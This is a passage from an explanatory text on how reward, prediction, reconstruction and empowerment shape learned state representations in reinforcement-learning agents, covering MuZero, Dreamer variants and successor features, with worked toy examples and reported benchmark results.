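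Rakelly and colleagues found this problem with a simpler, one-step relative of ACRO. In their game, a paddle catches falling fruit while ten coloured circles bounce around in the background. The action-predicting code lost information about the fruit, which the paddle doesn't control. A code trained on forward information kept it and supported good play. They warn, though, that with limited capacity this second code might represent a more complicated background instead of the fruit.

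An older remedy uses the reward to decide what belongs to the background. Earlier researchers had replaced bisimulation's yes-or-no test with a distance between states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder whose codes reproduce such a distance. For two observations i and j, the distance between the codes should match

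|rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ W(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards that followed, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the predicted distributions of the next code. W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Two frames that differ only in their clouds have a target distance of 0, so the encoder learns to give them the same code.

Zhang and colleagues compared this encoder with other methods on simulated robots. Against a plain background, a reconstruction-based method generally did best. When natural video played behind the robot, their encoder did substantially better than the others. In a simulated highway drive, an agent using their encoder covered 179 metres on average after 100,000 training steps, compared with 123 for an agent that learned straight from the pixels, though this result comes from only three runs. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026)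 has since added a bisimulation objective to a world model that learns by latent self-prediction, again to suppress irrelevant visual detail.

However, the code fits only one family of rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that an encoder trained on a walking robot also worked for standing and running, which depend on much the same facts. They expect it to fail for picking up objects, because training on a reward for walking does not push the encoder to represent them. The target distance also depends on what the agent has tried. At the toy crossing, a car that always waits receives 0 at either colour and then faces the same odds of red and green, so the target distance between the colours stays at 0 until the car has sometimes gone.

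### Relevant coin flips

An encoder should discard information about bouncing circles and drifting clouds. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) studied the opposite case, an exogenous feature that the agent needs but cannot predict. Similarly, each new card in a card game affects the best play but is hard to predict from the previous card.

The main environment shows a grey image of 12 by 12 pixels. Striped patterns fill the background and shift in a fixed way at every step, so an encoder can learn to predict them. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner displays a single bit, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 if it doesn't. The patch is easy to see, but the bit is a new coin flip at every step, so it carries no information about the next image.

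Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six different objectives on 20,000 steps of random actions. The baseline is latent self-prediction in the style of JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). A second objective also gives the predictor the action, and two others train the encoder so that the agent's action can be inferred from the codes. The fifth adds reward prediction, and the sixth is reconstruction. Pendharkar then used a linear classifier to predict the bit from the frozen code. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, averaged over three runs, in the main environment and in a second one that looks like a simple grid world.

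| Training objective | Main environment | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Latent self-prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Self-prediction given the action | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Self-prediction with a controllability objective | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Self-prediction with inverse dynamics | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Self-prediction with reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Guessing gives 0.50. Pendharkar trained no agents on these codes, but an agent that acted on the classifier's prediction would earn these amounts per step, since the reward is 1 whenever the action matches the bit. The two figures of about 0.6 varied a lot between runs, and Pendharkar suspects that the random actions sometimes carried a little information about the bit by chance.

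The four reward-free predictive codes had not collapsed. In the main environment they still varied in about 40 independent directions, but none of these directions gave the classifier more than a trace of information about the bit. Reconstruction keeps the bit because its loss counts every pixel, predictable or not, so it also keeps everything else. Pendharkar checked this by testing all four combinations of controllable or exogenous and relevant or irrelevant bits. Reconstruction kept the bit in all four cases, while the code trained with reward kept it only in the two where it was relevant.

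In the two-door case, the encoder dropped the useful signal because it had room for only one bit. Here more room hardly helps. When Pendharkar enlarged the code from 16 numbers to 1,024, the classifier's accuracy under plain self-prediction rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. With reward, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to 512 numbers and fell to 0.91 at 1,024, which Pendharkar attributes to too little training for a code of that size.

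Reward labels on 2% of the recorded steps, or about 400 steps, were enough for the classifier to pass 0.75, the threshold Pendharkar had set for keeping the feature. The classifier reached 0.72 with labels on 1% of the steps, 0.77 with 2%, and 1.00 with 5%.

Recorded behaviour can also carry information about the goal. When the recordings came from an agent that mostly chose the right action, the inverse-dynamics objective kept the bit perfectly, because the bit now helped to predict the action. The training used no reward, but the agent in the recordings was already pursuing one. ACRO could learn about pedestrians in the same way, from recordings of drivers who brake for them.

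JEPA methods are designed to ignore what they cannot predict, since most unpredictable detail is useless. Pendharkar argues that unpredictable and useless are different properties, and the experiment varies the bit's predictability while keeping its relevance to the reward the same. In a further environment, where the bit stayed constant instead of being redrawn, self-prediction recovered it completely.

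Unpredictability may not explain the whole failure, because self-prediction given the action also left the bit at 0.51 when the action controlled it. The agent's action toggles that bit, so the present bit and the action together determine the next one, and a code that maximised forward information would have kept it. Some of the loss probably comes from how the networks were trained, since self-prediction can succeed by representing only the stripes.

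The evidence is also thin, since the study is a single-author preprint that uses toy images and three runs per condition. It doesn't test any large pretrained model, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often the problem arises in natural data. It may be rare for real traffic lights. If a light changes about every 30 seconds and a camera takes 30 frames a second, the probability that the light keeps its colour from one frame to the next is about 0.999. Its current colour then gives 0.99 bits of information about its colour in the next frame, so a video predictor is more likely to leave out the light because it is small than because it is unpredictable.

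### Why the sufficiency proof still holds

Pendharkar's patch determines the reward, but a code can drop it without losing any forward information. This doesn't contradict the proof by Rakelly and colleagues that forward information is sufficient, because their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone.

In Pendharkar's environment, the reward depends on whether the action matches the present bit. The next image contains the shifted stripes and a new coin flip whatever the agent did, so it shows no trace of the outcome. Rakelly and colleagues mention this exception, writing that forward information can be insufficient if the reward depends on the action together with something redrawn at each step.

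Suppose the next image also displayed the payoff, for example as a second patch that lights up after a correct action. With random actions, the payoff equals 1 half of the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The action alone gives no information about the payoff, but the action and the old bit together determine it. Keeping the old bit would therefore raise the forward information by 1 bit, and a code that maximised forward information could no longer drop that bit. The reward would again be a function of the state, as the proof requires.

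Pendharkar's reward objective changes the training target in much the same way without changing the images, and a designer could use either approach. However, the proof covers only a learner that finds the best possible code, and Pendharkar's action-conditioned networks missed even the bit they controlled. The experiment doesn't show whether such networks would find the old bit once the payoff was visible.

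### Bodies that sense food and pain

An animal can sense many of the outcomes that matter to it. A bird that eats a berry tastes it and later feels full or sick. If the bird's brain predicts taste and pain as well as sights, and takes the bird's own actions into account, representing the berry's colour helps it make those predictions, even if the colours of successive berries follow no pattern. The encoder can learn to represent colour without a separate reward signal because the bird's taste buds and pain receptors already make the consequences of eating part of what it predicts.

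This helps only with consequences that fall within the time span the predictor is trained on. If a berry causes sickness three hours later, a code trained to predict only the next moment can drop the berry's colour. Prediction also gives the bits about pain no extra weight, as in the example of the two doors, so an encoder with limited capacity may drop the cue for pain and keep the cue for a harmless tickle.

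A machine's sensors often miss some of what happens to it. A car that learns from its own camera will have video of collisions and much of what leads up to them. But if it runs a red light on an empty road, the fine arrives by post and doesn't appear in the video.

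## How reward shapes what an agent represents

The fine never appears in the car's video, but a designer can still enter it as a reward of −10 for that drive. The reward should change what the car does next time. It may also change what the encoder keeps, depending on how the designer connected the parts of the network.

### Routes from reward to the encoder

A neural network learns by making a prediction, measuring the error and adjusting its weights. The gradient shows how to change each weight, in direction and relative size, to reduce the error fastest. Training computes the gradient backwards, from the output towards the input, so an error in a predicted reward can alter both the layers that made the prediction and the encoder beneath them. Engineers can block this path with a "stop-gradient", after which the upper layers still learn from their errors but the encoder doesn't.

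Suppose an encoder sees a light and a cloud, each of which is +1 or −1 at random, and has to compress them into one number:

z = a × light + b × cloud

Both a and b start at 0.5. The reward equals the light, and the system uses z as its prediction of the reward. Raising a and lowering b reduces the average squared error, so a first small update might move them to 0.55 and 0.45, and later updates take them to 1 and 0. Training on the reward therefore strengthens the light's contribution to the code and removes the cloud's.

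With a stop-gradient, a and b stay at 0.5. The system can only learn how much to rely on z, and its best prediction leaves half of the variance in the reward unexplained. But if the frozen code had stored the light and the cloud as two separate numbers, the system could have used the light, ignored the cloud and predicted the reward without error. The reward would then have affected only which parts of the code the system used, because the code itself was learned from another objective.

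Real agents often combine several routes:

- Value and policy errors. Many agents have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates the return. If both read the same code, the errors of both can train the encoder.
- Reward prediction. A small extra network, called a head, reads the code and predicts the reward, and its errors train the encoder.
- Readout only. The encoder learns from something other than reward, and the actor and critic learn to use a code that they cannot change.

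Reward also affects the encoder through the agent's behaviour, and a stop-gradient doesn't prevent this. An agent that seeks reward spends more time in places that bring reward, so its encoder learns from more images of those places. An encoder trained on such an agent's experience has therefore not learned entirely without reward, even if it gets no reward gradients.

### MuZero

MuZero is a game-playing system whose encoder learns only from reward, value and policy. Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the true rules of each game, while MuZero plans with a model that it has learned. One cycle runs as follows:

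1. The encoder turns the recent observations, such as the latest screens of an Atari game, into a code.
2. A prediction network reads the code and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which estimates the return.
3. A dynamics network takes the code and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next code.
4. A tree search repeats steps 2 and 3 to explore many sequences of actions inside the model. The agent then favours the first action that the search tried most often.
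5. For training, the system takes a recorded moment and runs the model forward for five steps with the actions that the agent really took. It compares each predicted reward with the actual reward, each value with an estimate based on the rewards that followed, and each policy with the search's choices.

Leaving aside a penalty on large weights, the training loss is

L = Σₖ [reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ]

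where k counts the steps from the recorded moment. All of these errors flow back through the dynamics network to the encoder. No term in the loss compares a code with a later observation, or even with the code of a later observation.

At the toy crossing, the model has to predict −10 for going at red and 1 for going at green. If the recordings contain both, the prediction errors push the codes for red and green apart. Reducing these errors doesn't require representing the cloud. The system would also learn to separate the colours if the camera delivered the reward one step late, because the model has to predict rewards several steps ahead. A code trained to predict only the immediate reward failed in that case.

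MuZero's model can follow internal rules that look nothing like the game's, provided they lead to good plans. Grimm and colleagues formalised this idea as value equivalence. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was 693% of a human player's after 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play per game. This result shows that reward can train a good encoder, but not that it can do so quickly.

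### Dreamer

Dreamer is a family of agents that combine reward with the prediction and reconstruction of observations. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learns in two linked processes.

The first process trains a world model on recorded experience. An encoder turns each image into a code, using a recurrent memory of earlier steps. The model also predicts the code from this memory and the latest action, before it receives the image. Three heads take the memory and the code as input. One reconstructs the image, one predicts the reward and one predicts whether the episode will continue.

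In the second process, the actor practices in imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the next code and reward. They repeat this for about 15 steps, and the critic estimates the return beyond that point. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to high returns, without the model having to generate images.

Two parts of Dreamer's loss bring its predicted code and its actual code closer together. One moves the predicted code towards the actual code. The other, with a tenth of the weight, moves the actual code towards the prediction, which favours codes that are easy to predict. Giving this second part more weight produces a simpler code. Hafner and colleagues explain that earlier world models needed a higher weight for complex scenes, because such scenes contain details that don't matter for control, and a lower one for games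 in which single pixels matter. DreamerV3 avoids this adjustment by switching off both parts once the gap between prediction and code falls below about 1.44 bits.

Reconstruction works against this simplification. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that reconstructing an observation requires all of its information to pass through the model's hidden state. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers to reconstruct, while the reward is a single number. If each number counted equally, the reward would make up less than 0.01% of the targets.

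Ma, Wu and colleagues addressed this imbalance in *HarmonyDream* (2024). They found that giving the reward loss more weight helped agents learn from less experience, and built a method that automatically adjusts the weights so that neither loss dominates. This has the same effect as the weight w at the two doors.

DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without recordings of human play or a planned series of lessons. It found at least one in every training run, although by the end of training it found one in only 0.4% of episodes. In Atari, its median score was 830% of a human player's, compared with MuZero's 693% for the same number of frames. But the agents differ in much besides whether they reconstruct their observations, so we can't tell from these scores how much the training signals contributed to the gap.

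### Blocking one signal at a time

A stop-gradient is a more direct test. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, used one to prevent reward errors from changing the code. The agent did better on 15 games, worse on 22 and about the same on 18. If each of the 37 games that changed were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Blocking the image gradients made the agent worse on far more games.

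Fifteen games improved. The code has to cover situations the agent has not yet reached, and fitting it closely to the rewards found so far may make it less useful there.

Hafner and colleagues repeated the test with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. In one condition, they blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction, and in the other, they blocked those from reconstruction. Their learning curves show that performance depends mainly on reconstruction. In the 2023 version of their paper, they add that the reward and value gradients further improve performance on some of the tasks.

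Reward-free signals other than reconstruction can also build a usable code. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021) trained an encoder on randomly generated prediction tasks. In each task, a function with random weights turns an image into one number. The encoder's code is used to predict how much this number will change if the agent takes a given random sequence of actions and then follows its usual policy.

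A grid world shows why arbitrary questions can help. The agent moves around a room of 7 by 7 squares and earns a reward for reaching one square in the top row. In one test, the code had to predict only whether the agent would bump into a wall after certain moves. Predictions for a single move in each direction reveal only which walls are next to the agent, so they can divide the 49 squares into only 9 groups. Predictions for up to three moves differ for every square. A code that supports them therefore contains the agent's exact position, which is everything needed to estimate the return, even though none of the questions are about the reward. Zheng and colleagues found that both looking further ahead and conditioning on actions improved the code.

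They then blocked all gradients from the actor and critic to the encoder. Agents whose encoders learned only from random predictions outperformed an actor-critic agent that trained its whole network on reward. This was surprising, although the plain actor-critic was a modest baseline even in 2021, two years after MuZero. The result shows that reward can train an encoder poorly in an ordinary agent, but not that random predictions beat every method of learning from reward. The policy still learned from reward, and it determined both the experience that the encoder received and part of what the encoder learned to predict.

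*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaces Dreamer's reconstruction with latent self-prediction. The encoder first turns each image into a list of continuous numbers, and the model uses its memory to predict this list for the next image. A stop-gradient keeps the target fixed, and the predictor learns faster than the encoder, which helps prevent collapse.

The test environment was Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with a list of achievements to unlock. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements. For example, unlocking a new achievement in 1% of episodes raises the score more than improving the success rate of an old one from 90% to 100%. An agent that acts at random scores about 1.6%.

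| What trains the encoder | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Self-prediction and reward | 16.2% |
| Reconstruction and reward, as in DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| Self-prediction, with the reward head's gradients blocked | 12.7% |
| Reward, without reconstruction or the new self-prediction | 3.2% |

The score fell by 3.5 points without the reward head's gradients and by 13 points without the new self-prediction. Removing the new self-prediction does not quite test reward alone, because the agent still had Dreamer's original loss for predicting its own codes. This original loss was not enough by itself, but it mattered. When Hauri and Zenke removed it and kept the new self-prediction, the score was 6.3%.

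Their agent matches DreamerV3 on the Crafter score but collected less total reward, averaging 9.8 compared with a published 11.7. Other replacements for reconstruction have done worse. The agent in *MuDreamer* learns to predict values and the actions it took, somewhat as MuZero does. It performs about as well as Dreamer on Atari and simulated robots, and better against natural backgrounds, but scored only 7.3% when Hauri and Zenke ran it on Crafter. They suspect that actions in Crafter provide too weak a signal.

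### Separating relevant content from the rest

Some designers keep a code built by reconstruction and use reward to organise it. Dreamer 4, the 2025 successor to DreamerV3, trains its encoder to reconstruct video without reward or action signals, then freezes the encoder and trains the world model on the resulting codes. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of this type and adds a layer that rearranges the frozen code into four groups, one for each combination of controllable or exogenous and relevant or irrelevant.

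Two rules help put the right content in each group. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and a reward predictor reads only the two relevant groups. All four groups together must still let a decoder rebuild the original frozen code, which protects information from being lost while reward influences where it goes. The traffic light belongs in the group for relevant things the car doesn't control. An earlier method, Denoised MDPs, would have discarded the light because it kept only what was both relevant and controllable.

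To test whether the groups worked, Jha and colleagues changed only the background of a scene. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the code fell into the irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding halves of the original code.

They then used the model for planning and scored the results on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. On ten familiar tasks, the rearranged code raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199. A control model that received the same amount of extra training without the four groups scored 0.167, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. On six altered versions of the tasks, the average rose from 0.246 to 0.307. The improvement came from new backgrounds and a new object, while scores fell in all three mazes with a new layout. In four entirely new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than chance.

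These gains are small and uneven, and Jha and colleagues give no significance tests. All the scores are far below the expert's. The evidence from the background test that reward can sort a code is stronger than the evidence from the planning scores that sorting improves behaviour.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) removes irrelevant content before it reaches the encoder. The agent divides each image into an 8-by-8 grid and assigns each cell a level of attention based on what it has seen so far. The encoder receives the image with low-attention cells dimmed, and the decoder has to reconstruct only this dimmed version. A penalty on total attention encourages the agent to ignore most of the image.

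With this penalty alone, the easiest solution would be to ignore everything. Islam and Huber considered using reward to prevent this but judged it too sparse and delayed. Instead, they require that the action the agent took between two frames can be inferred from the encoder's output. In a task with a running cheetah, attention settled on the legs, with little on the torso or background.

| Average return over six tasks | DreamerV3 | TaskSense |
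|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 777 | 708 |
| Distracting background | 397 | 490 |

The distracting background was a new natural image at every step, so it was unpredictable, but DreamerV3's code still had to describe it for reconstruction. Ignoring the background helped TaskSense in these scenes, but the same filtering seems to have removed something useful from some of the plain scenes. In a plain scene where a simulated figure has to run, TaskSense's return was 474, compared with 724 for DreamerV3.

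TaskSense selects information that reveals the agent's actions, but Islam and Huber acknowledge that reward can depend on other information. At the toy crossing, inverse dynamics gives no reason to keep the light's colour, so the agent would have to learn from the reward head to look at the light.

### The costs of relying on reward alone

Reward usually contains far less information than observations do. In the Minecraft task, an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. It also gets tiny rewards and penalties for changes in health. Even if the agent reaches every milestone, a record of when the 12 milestone rewards arrived holds only about 150 bits. The images from the same episode contain over 440 million numbers. Most of these numbers are redundant or irrelevant, but the images still give an encoder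 much more to learn from than the rewards do.

A critic makes the reward signal more frequent by estimating the return at every step, but it cannot add information about rewards the agent has never found. Until the agent finds its first reward, the correct prediction is 0 everywhere, and a code that represents every situation identically is enough to make this prediction.

Delay makes the problem worse because DreamerV3 multiplies future rewards by 0.997 for each step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 5% of its full value. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond, and after that many steps the discounted reward is practically 0. The earlier milestones are therefore essential, and people chose them using their knowledge of how to reach a diamond.

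Training on sparse rewards can also make it harder for a network to learn later. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) found that networks trained on a series of value targets became slower to fit new ones. Performance suffered most in tasks with sparse rewards.

Designers often add prediction to compensate for limited experience. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, adds latent self-prediction to MuZero's reward, value and policy losses. With two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it averaged 190% of a human player's score, compared with 125% for DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues list both figures but caution that EfficientZero used different game settings and several other techniques.

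Another problem arises when the goal changes. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded only at red doors, and its encoder learns to code each door as red or not red. In its next task, the robot is rewarded only at green doors, but green and blue doors now share a code. If the two colours are equally common, the robot can only guess between them and is right half the time. An encoder that had kept all three colours apart would let it choose correctly every time. The robot can recover if its encoder can still learn, but it needs new experience to learn to separate green from blue, even though its camera images always showed the difference.

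The size of this drawback depends on how much the old and new rewards have in common. It was small for Zhang and colleagues' walking robot, whose encoder also worked for standing and running, but it would be large for a reward that depended on one of the bits Pendharkar's reward-trained code dropped. Work on the recent Dreamer variants does not show how large it is in richer worlds. Jha and colleagues, for example, changed backgrounds, objects and mazes, but never changed only the reward while keeping the scene the same.

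### Shaping the code or selecting from it

The Crafter agent kept 12.7 of its 16.2 points when reward gradients were blocked from reaching its encoder. The loss suggests that reward does some of the shaping, since blocking the gradients would do no harm if reward only selected from a finished code. But the result is much closer to selection than to reward doing all the shaping, which would have left the blocked agent with nothing useful. Results from DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 are similar.

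However, these benchmarks favour selection. Video game designers draw mostly what a player needs, so a code that describes the whole screen will usually include what the reward depends on. In a more cluttered world, the same approach uses much of the code for irrelevant detail. DreamerV3 lost about half its average return when Islam and Huber put natural images behind the robots, even though its reward gradients were still active.

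MuZero is the main evidence that reward can shape a good representation without reconstruction. This approach suits a fixed task with plenty of experience, such as a board game that a computer can play against itself millions of times. A household robot has less experience to learn from and may be given new tasks, so it has more to gain from a representation learned by prediction.

Even then, the robot's encoder may need some reward gradient to keep relevant features that don't help with prediction. A modest amount of reward may be enough, as a few reward labels were in Pendharkar's toy images.

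## Representations that serve many goals

A household robot that gets new tasks throughout its life has no single reward on which to train its encoder. But its designer knows that every task will require the robot to change its surroundings, and may also know what kinds of reward are possible. Before anyone names a task, the designer can use either fact to choose what information the encoder keeps.

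### Influence as a purpose

Inverse-dynamics methods such as ACRO select features relevant to control by learning to infer the agent's action from two observations. But the features they keep also depend on whose behaviour was recorded. If the recorded people turn up the radio whenever the sky is grey, cloud cover helps predict their action, so training encourages the encoder to keep it.

An agent that maximises empowerment chooses its own behaviour instead of learning from recordings. Its empowerment in a starting state s₀ is

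E(s₀) = max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

Z is a skill, meaning a policy the agent picks at the start, and S⁺ is a state it reaches later. The maximum is over the probabilities of picking each skill. A robot at a crossroads that can reach the end of any of four corridors has 2 bits of empowerment, because its final position identifies which of the four skills it picked. If two of the corridors lead to the same place, there are only three outcomes, and its empowerment drops to 1.58 bits.

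Most practical methods train a second network, the discriminator, to guess the skill from the starting state and the later state. Bastankhah and colleagues show that this produces a forward code for the starting state and a backward code for the later state. The forward code merges states that offer the same outcomes, even if the buttons that produce them have swapped places. The backward code merges states that the agent reaches in the same ways. Suppose a door is locked half the time. The robot walks to it by the same route whether it is locked or open, so the two situations share a backward code. Their forward codes differ because the robot can go through the door only when it is open.

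The proof that these codes ignore irrelevant features divides the state into three parts. For a glider pilot, the glider's height is controllable (y). The pilot can't control rising air, but it affects what the controls can achieve (w). The pilot also can't control traffic on the road below, and it doesn't affect what the controls can achieve (e). No skill changes e, so observing e later doesn't help identify which skill the agent picked. Reacting to e doesn't widen the range of outcomes, because some policy that ignores e reaches the same values of y and w equally often. At least one optimal set of skills therefore ignores e. If the policies and codes also retain no more than they need, and e can move between all its values, both codes omit e.

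Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that acting matters, because a fixed set of recordings reflects the habits of whoever made it. They tested AC-State, an earlier inverse-dynamics method, and found that its codes kept noise when the policy that gathered the data depended even partly on that noise.

They also trained empowerment agents in a maze, on a simulated four-legged robot and in a simulated kitchen seen through a camera, each with added noise that persisted over time. Changing a real feature had at least about 1,000 times more effect on the code than changing a noise feature. New agents earned more reward when given the frozen codes than when given the raw, noisy observations. Raw noisy input is an easy baseline to beat, so this doesn't show that empowerment produces better codes than prediction.

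The guarantee covers only rewards that depend on y and w. Suppose a car's state consists of its position and the present colour of a traffic light. The colour doesn't affect how the car moves, so it belongs to e and the code can drop it, even if the driver is later fined for crossing at red. If a barrier came down at red, the colour would affect how the car moves and would belong to w. It would also belong to w if the state recorded the colour at which the car had crossed, as in the toy crossing example, because the colour would then determine which outcomes the car could reach. Inverse information is insufficient for a similar reason.

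Bastankhah and colleagues prove that backward codes distinguish all states that differ in y or w if these features change deterministically and any two such states can both be reached in n steps from some common start. But w changes independently of the agent, so n deterministic steps from one start always produce the same w. States with different values of w therefore fail the second condition, and the guarantee doesn't cover a barrier that opens and closes on a timer. They also show that without such conditions, even the two codes together can miss features that matter for control.

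### A map of expected visits

A designer who knows that the goal will be some reward on states can prepare for it by separating where the agent goes from what each place is worth. Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation for this in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from there:

V(s) = E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

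One can group these terms by place instead of by time. Let M(s, s′) be the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay. Then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. M contains no rewards. It satisfies M = I + γTM, where I counts the visit to the present state and T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy. Solving this gives M = (I − γT)⁻¹, the matrix form in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can also learn M by prediction, correcting its expected visits after each step just as Q-learning corrects its values.

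Suppose a robot in a row of three rooms always moves right and stays in room 3 once it gets there. If it starts in room 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.5, its discounted visit counts are 1 for room 1, where it is now, 0.5 for room 2, which it reaches one step later, and 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 for room 3, where it spends every step after that.

| Start | Visits to room 1 | Visits to room 2 | Visits to room 3 |
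|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the robot earns 10 for each step in room 3, the rooms are worth 5, 10 and 20. If the reward moves to room 2, the same table gives 5, 10 and 0 without the robot learning anything new about the building.

If the reward moves to room 1, the table gives 10, 0 and 0, but a robot that walked left to room 1 and stayed there would get 20, 10 and 5. The table is correct for a robot that always moves right, which never returns to room 1. Looking one step ahead helps only partly. From room 2, going left leads to a room worth 10 and going right to one worth 0, so the robot goes left. From room 3, both actions lead to rooms worth 0, so it has no reason to leave.

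A robot that had wandered at random while learning would do better here. Its table gives the rooms values of 14.7, 4 and 1.3, so by looking one step ahead it would go left from every room. But random wandering can also mislead. On a narrow path beside a cliff, a random walker usually falls, so its map undervalues whatever lies at the far end. A map of expected visits needs no reward, but it always depends on a particular way of behaving.

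### The hippocampus as a predictive map

The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, may contain a map of this kind. Its place cells each fire when an animal is in a particular place, and they are usually interpreted as encoding the animal's location. Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed in *The Hippocampus as a Predictive Map* (2017) that a place cell instead encodes how much the animal can expect to visit the cell's preferred location. In the three rooms, a cell for room 3 would fire at rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 as the robot approached.

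This fits several recordings of place cells. When rats run repeatedly along a track in one direction, their place cells start to fire before the animal reaches the original spot. Place fields also tend to bend around barriers, as expected if a place just behind a wall is many steps away.

Grid cells, found in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, fire at many points that form a regular lattice. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that these cells provide a compressed version of the map, made of the patterns that capture most of the variation in M. These patterns vary smoothly across a room and, like real grids, become distorted in irregular enclosures.

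The comparison was mostly between simulations and previously published recordings from other laboratories, and other models reproduce some of the same effects. For example, a simple rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire in sequence also produces the earlier firing on a track.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested the theory's behavioural prediction in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017). People learned which sequences of states led to which rewards. The experimenters then changed either the rewards at the end or the connections between the states. An agent that relied only on a stored M would adapt immediately to new rewards, but when the connections changed it would keep its old choices until it had experienced the new routes. People adapted better to new rewards than to new connections, but they still adapted somewhat to the new connections.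 They seem to combine a stored map with planning from a more detailed model.

### Which rewards a short code can serve

There are too many possible camera images for a table with one column per state. Successor features replace the columns with a short list of features, φ(s), such as "near a door" or "holding a cup". The agent learns ψ(s), the expected discounted total of each feature. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that this reduces to Dayan's map when each feature marks a single state. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w · φ(s), then the value is w · ψ(s). *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) points out that ψ is enough to compute the value of every reward of this form. The agent needs only the weights, which it can fit from a modest number of rewarded examples.

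These values still belong to the policy behind ψ. Forward-backward representations deal with this by learning a whole family of policies. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced them in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). Each policy has a label z, a list of d numbers. One network, F, describes a state, an action and a label, and another, B, describes a place that the agent may visit. Training fits them so that

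expected visits to s′ = F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the data. The policy with label z always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

When given a reward function r, the agent sets z to the average of r(s′) × B(s′) over the data. Multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and summing gives F(s, a, z) · z, the action value of policy z. Policy z picks the action with the highest value under its own behaviour, so it is optimal. This holds for every reward function without further learning, but only if the fit is exact. An exact fit generally requires vectors with about as many entries as there are states.

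A shorter code necessarily works better for some rewards than for others. Suppose the robot in the three rooms keeps two features, one that is 1 everywhere and one that is 1, 0 and −1 from left to right. A reward of 1 in each end room and −2 in the middle is orthogonal to both features. If the data cover the rooms equally, the best weights are both 0, and the robot behaves as if there were no reward.

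Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, worked out which features to keep when the rewards are unknown. He considered three families of rewards: random rewards everywhere, a single random goal, and a random scattering of rewards and penalties. The same features are best on average for all three. They are the rewards for which the choice of action makes the most difference, relative to the size of the reward.

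The best features depend on how far ahead the agent looks, which is set by the discount factor γ. Ollivier finds that in a deterministic world, they capture long-range variation in reward when γ is close to 1 and short-range variation when it is close to 0. For example, in a long ring of rooms, the reward might rise and fall in a regular wave while the reference policy steps left or right at random. The agent's direction matters little if the wave is very short, because the highs and lows average out either way, or very long, because the rooms on either side are worth almost the same. Direction matters most when the wave is about 14 rooms long for a γ of 0.9, and about 44 rooms long for a γ of 0.99.

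Ollivier also shows that a common measure of error, the Bellman gap, can't identify these features. The gap is the difference between an action's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. For the first two families of reward, the average squared gap depends only on the number of independent features. With three rooms and two actions there are six state-action pairs, so any two independent features leave an average squared gap of 6 − 2 = 4, whether or not they are useful for choosing actions.

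His results apply to agents that stay close to the policy that gathered the data, and he gives no method for learning the best features. The results may explain an earlier comparison he cites, in which forward-backward representations and smooth features called Laplacian eigenfunctions did best on average. Features learned by reconstruction or inverse dynamics were among those that did less well.

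### The price of not knowing the goal

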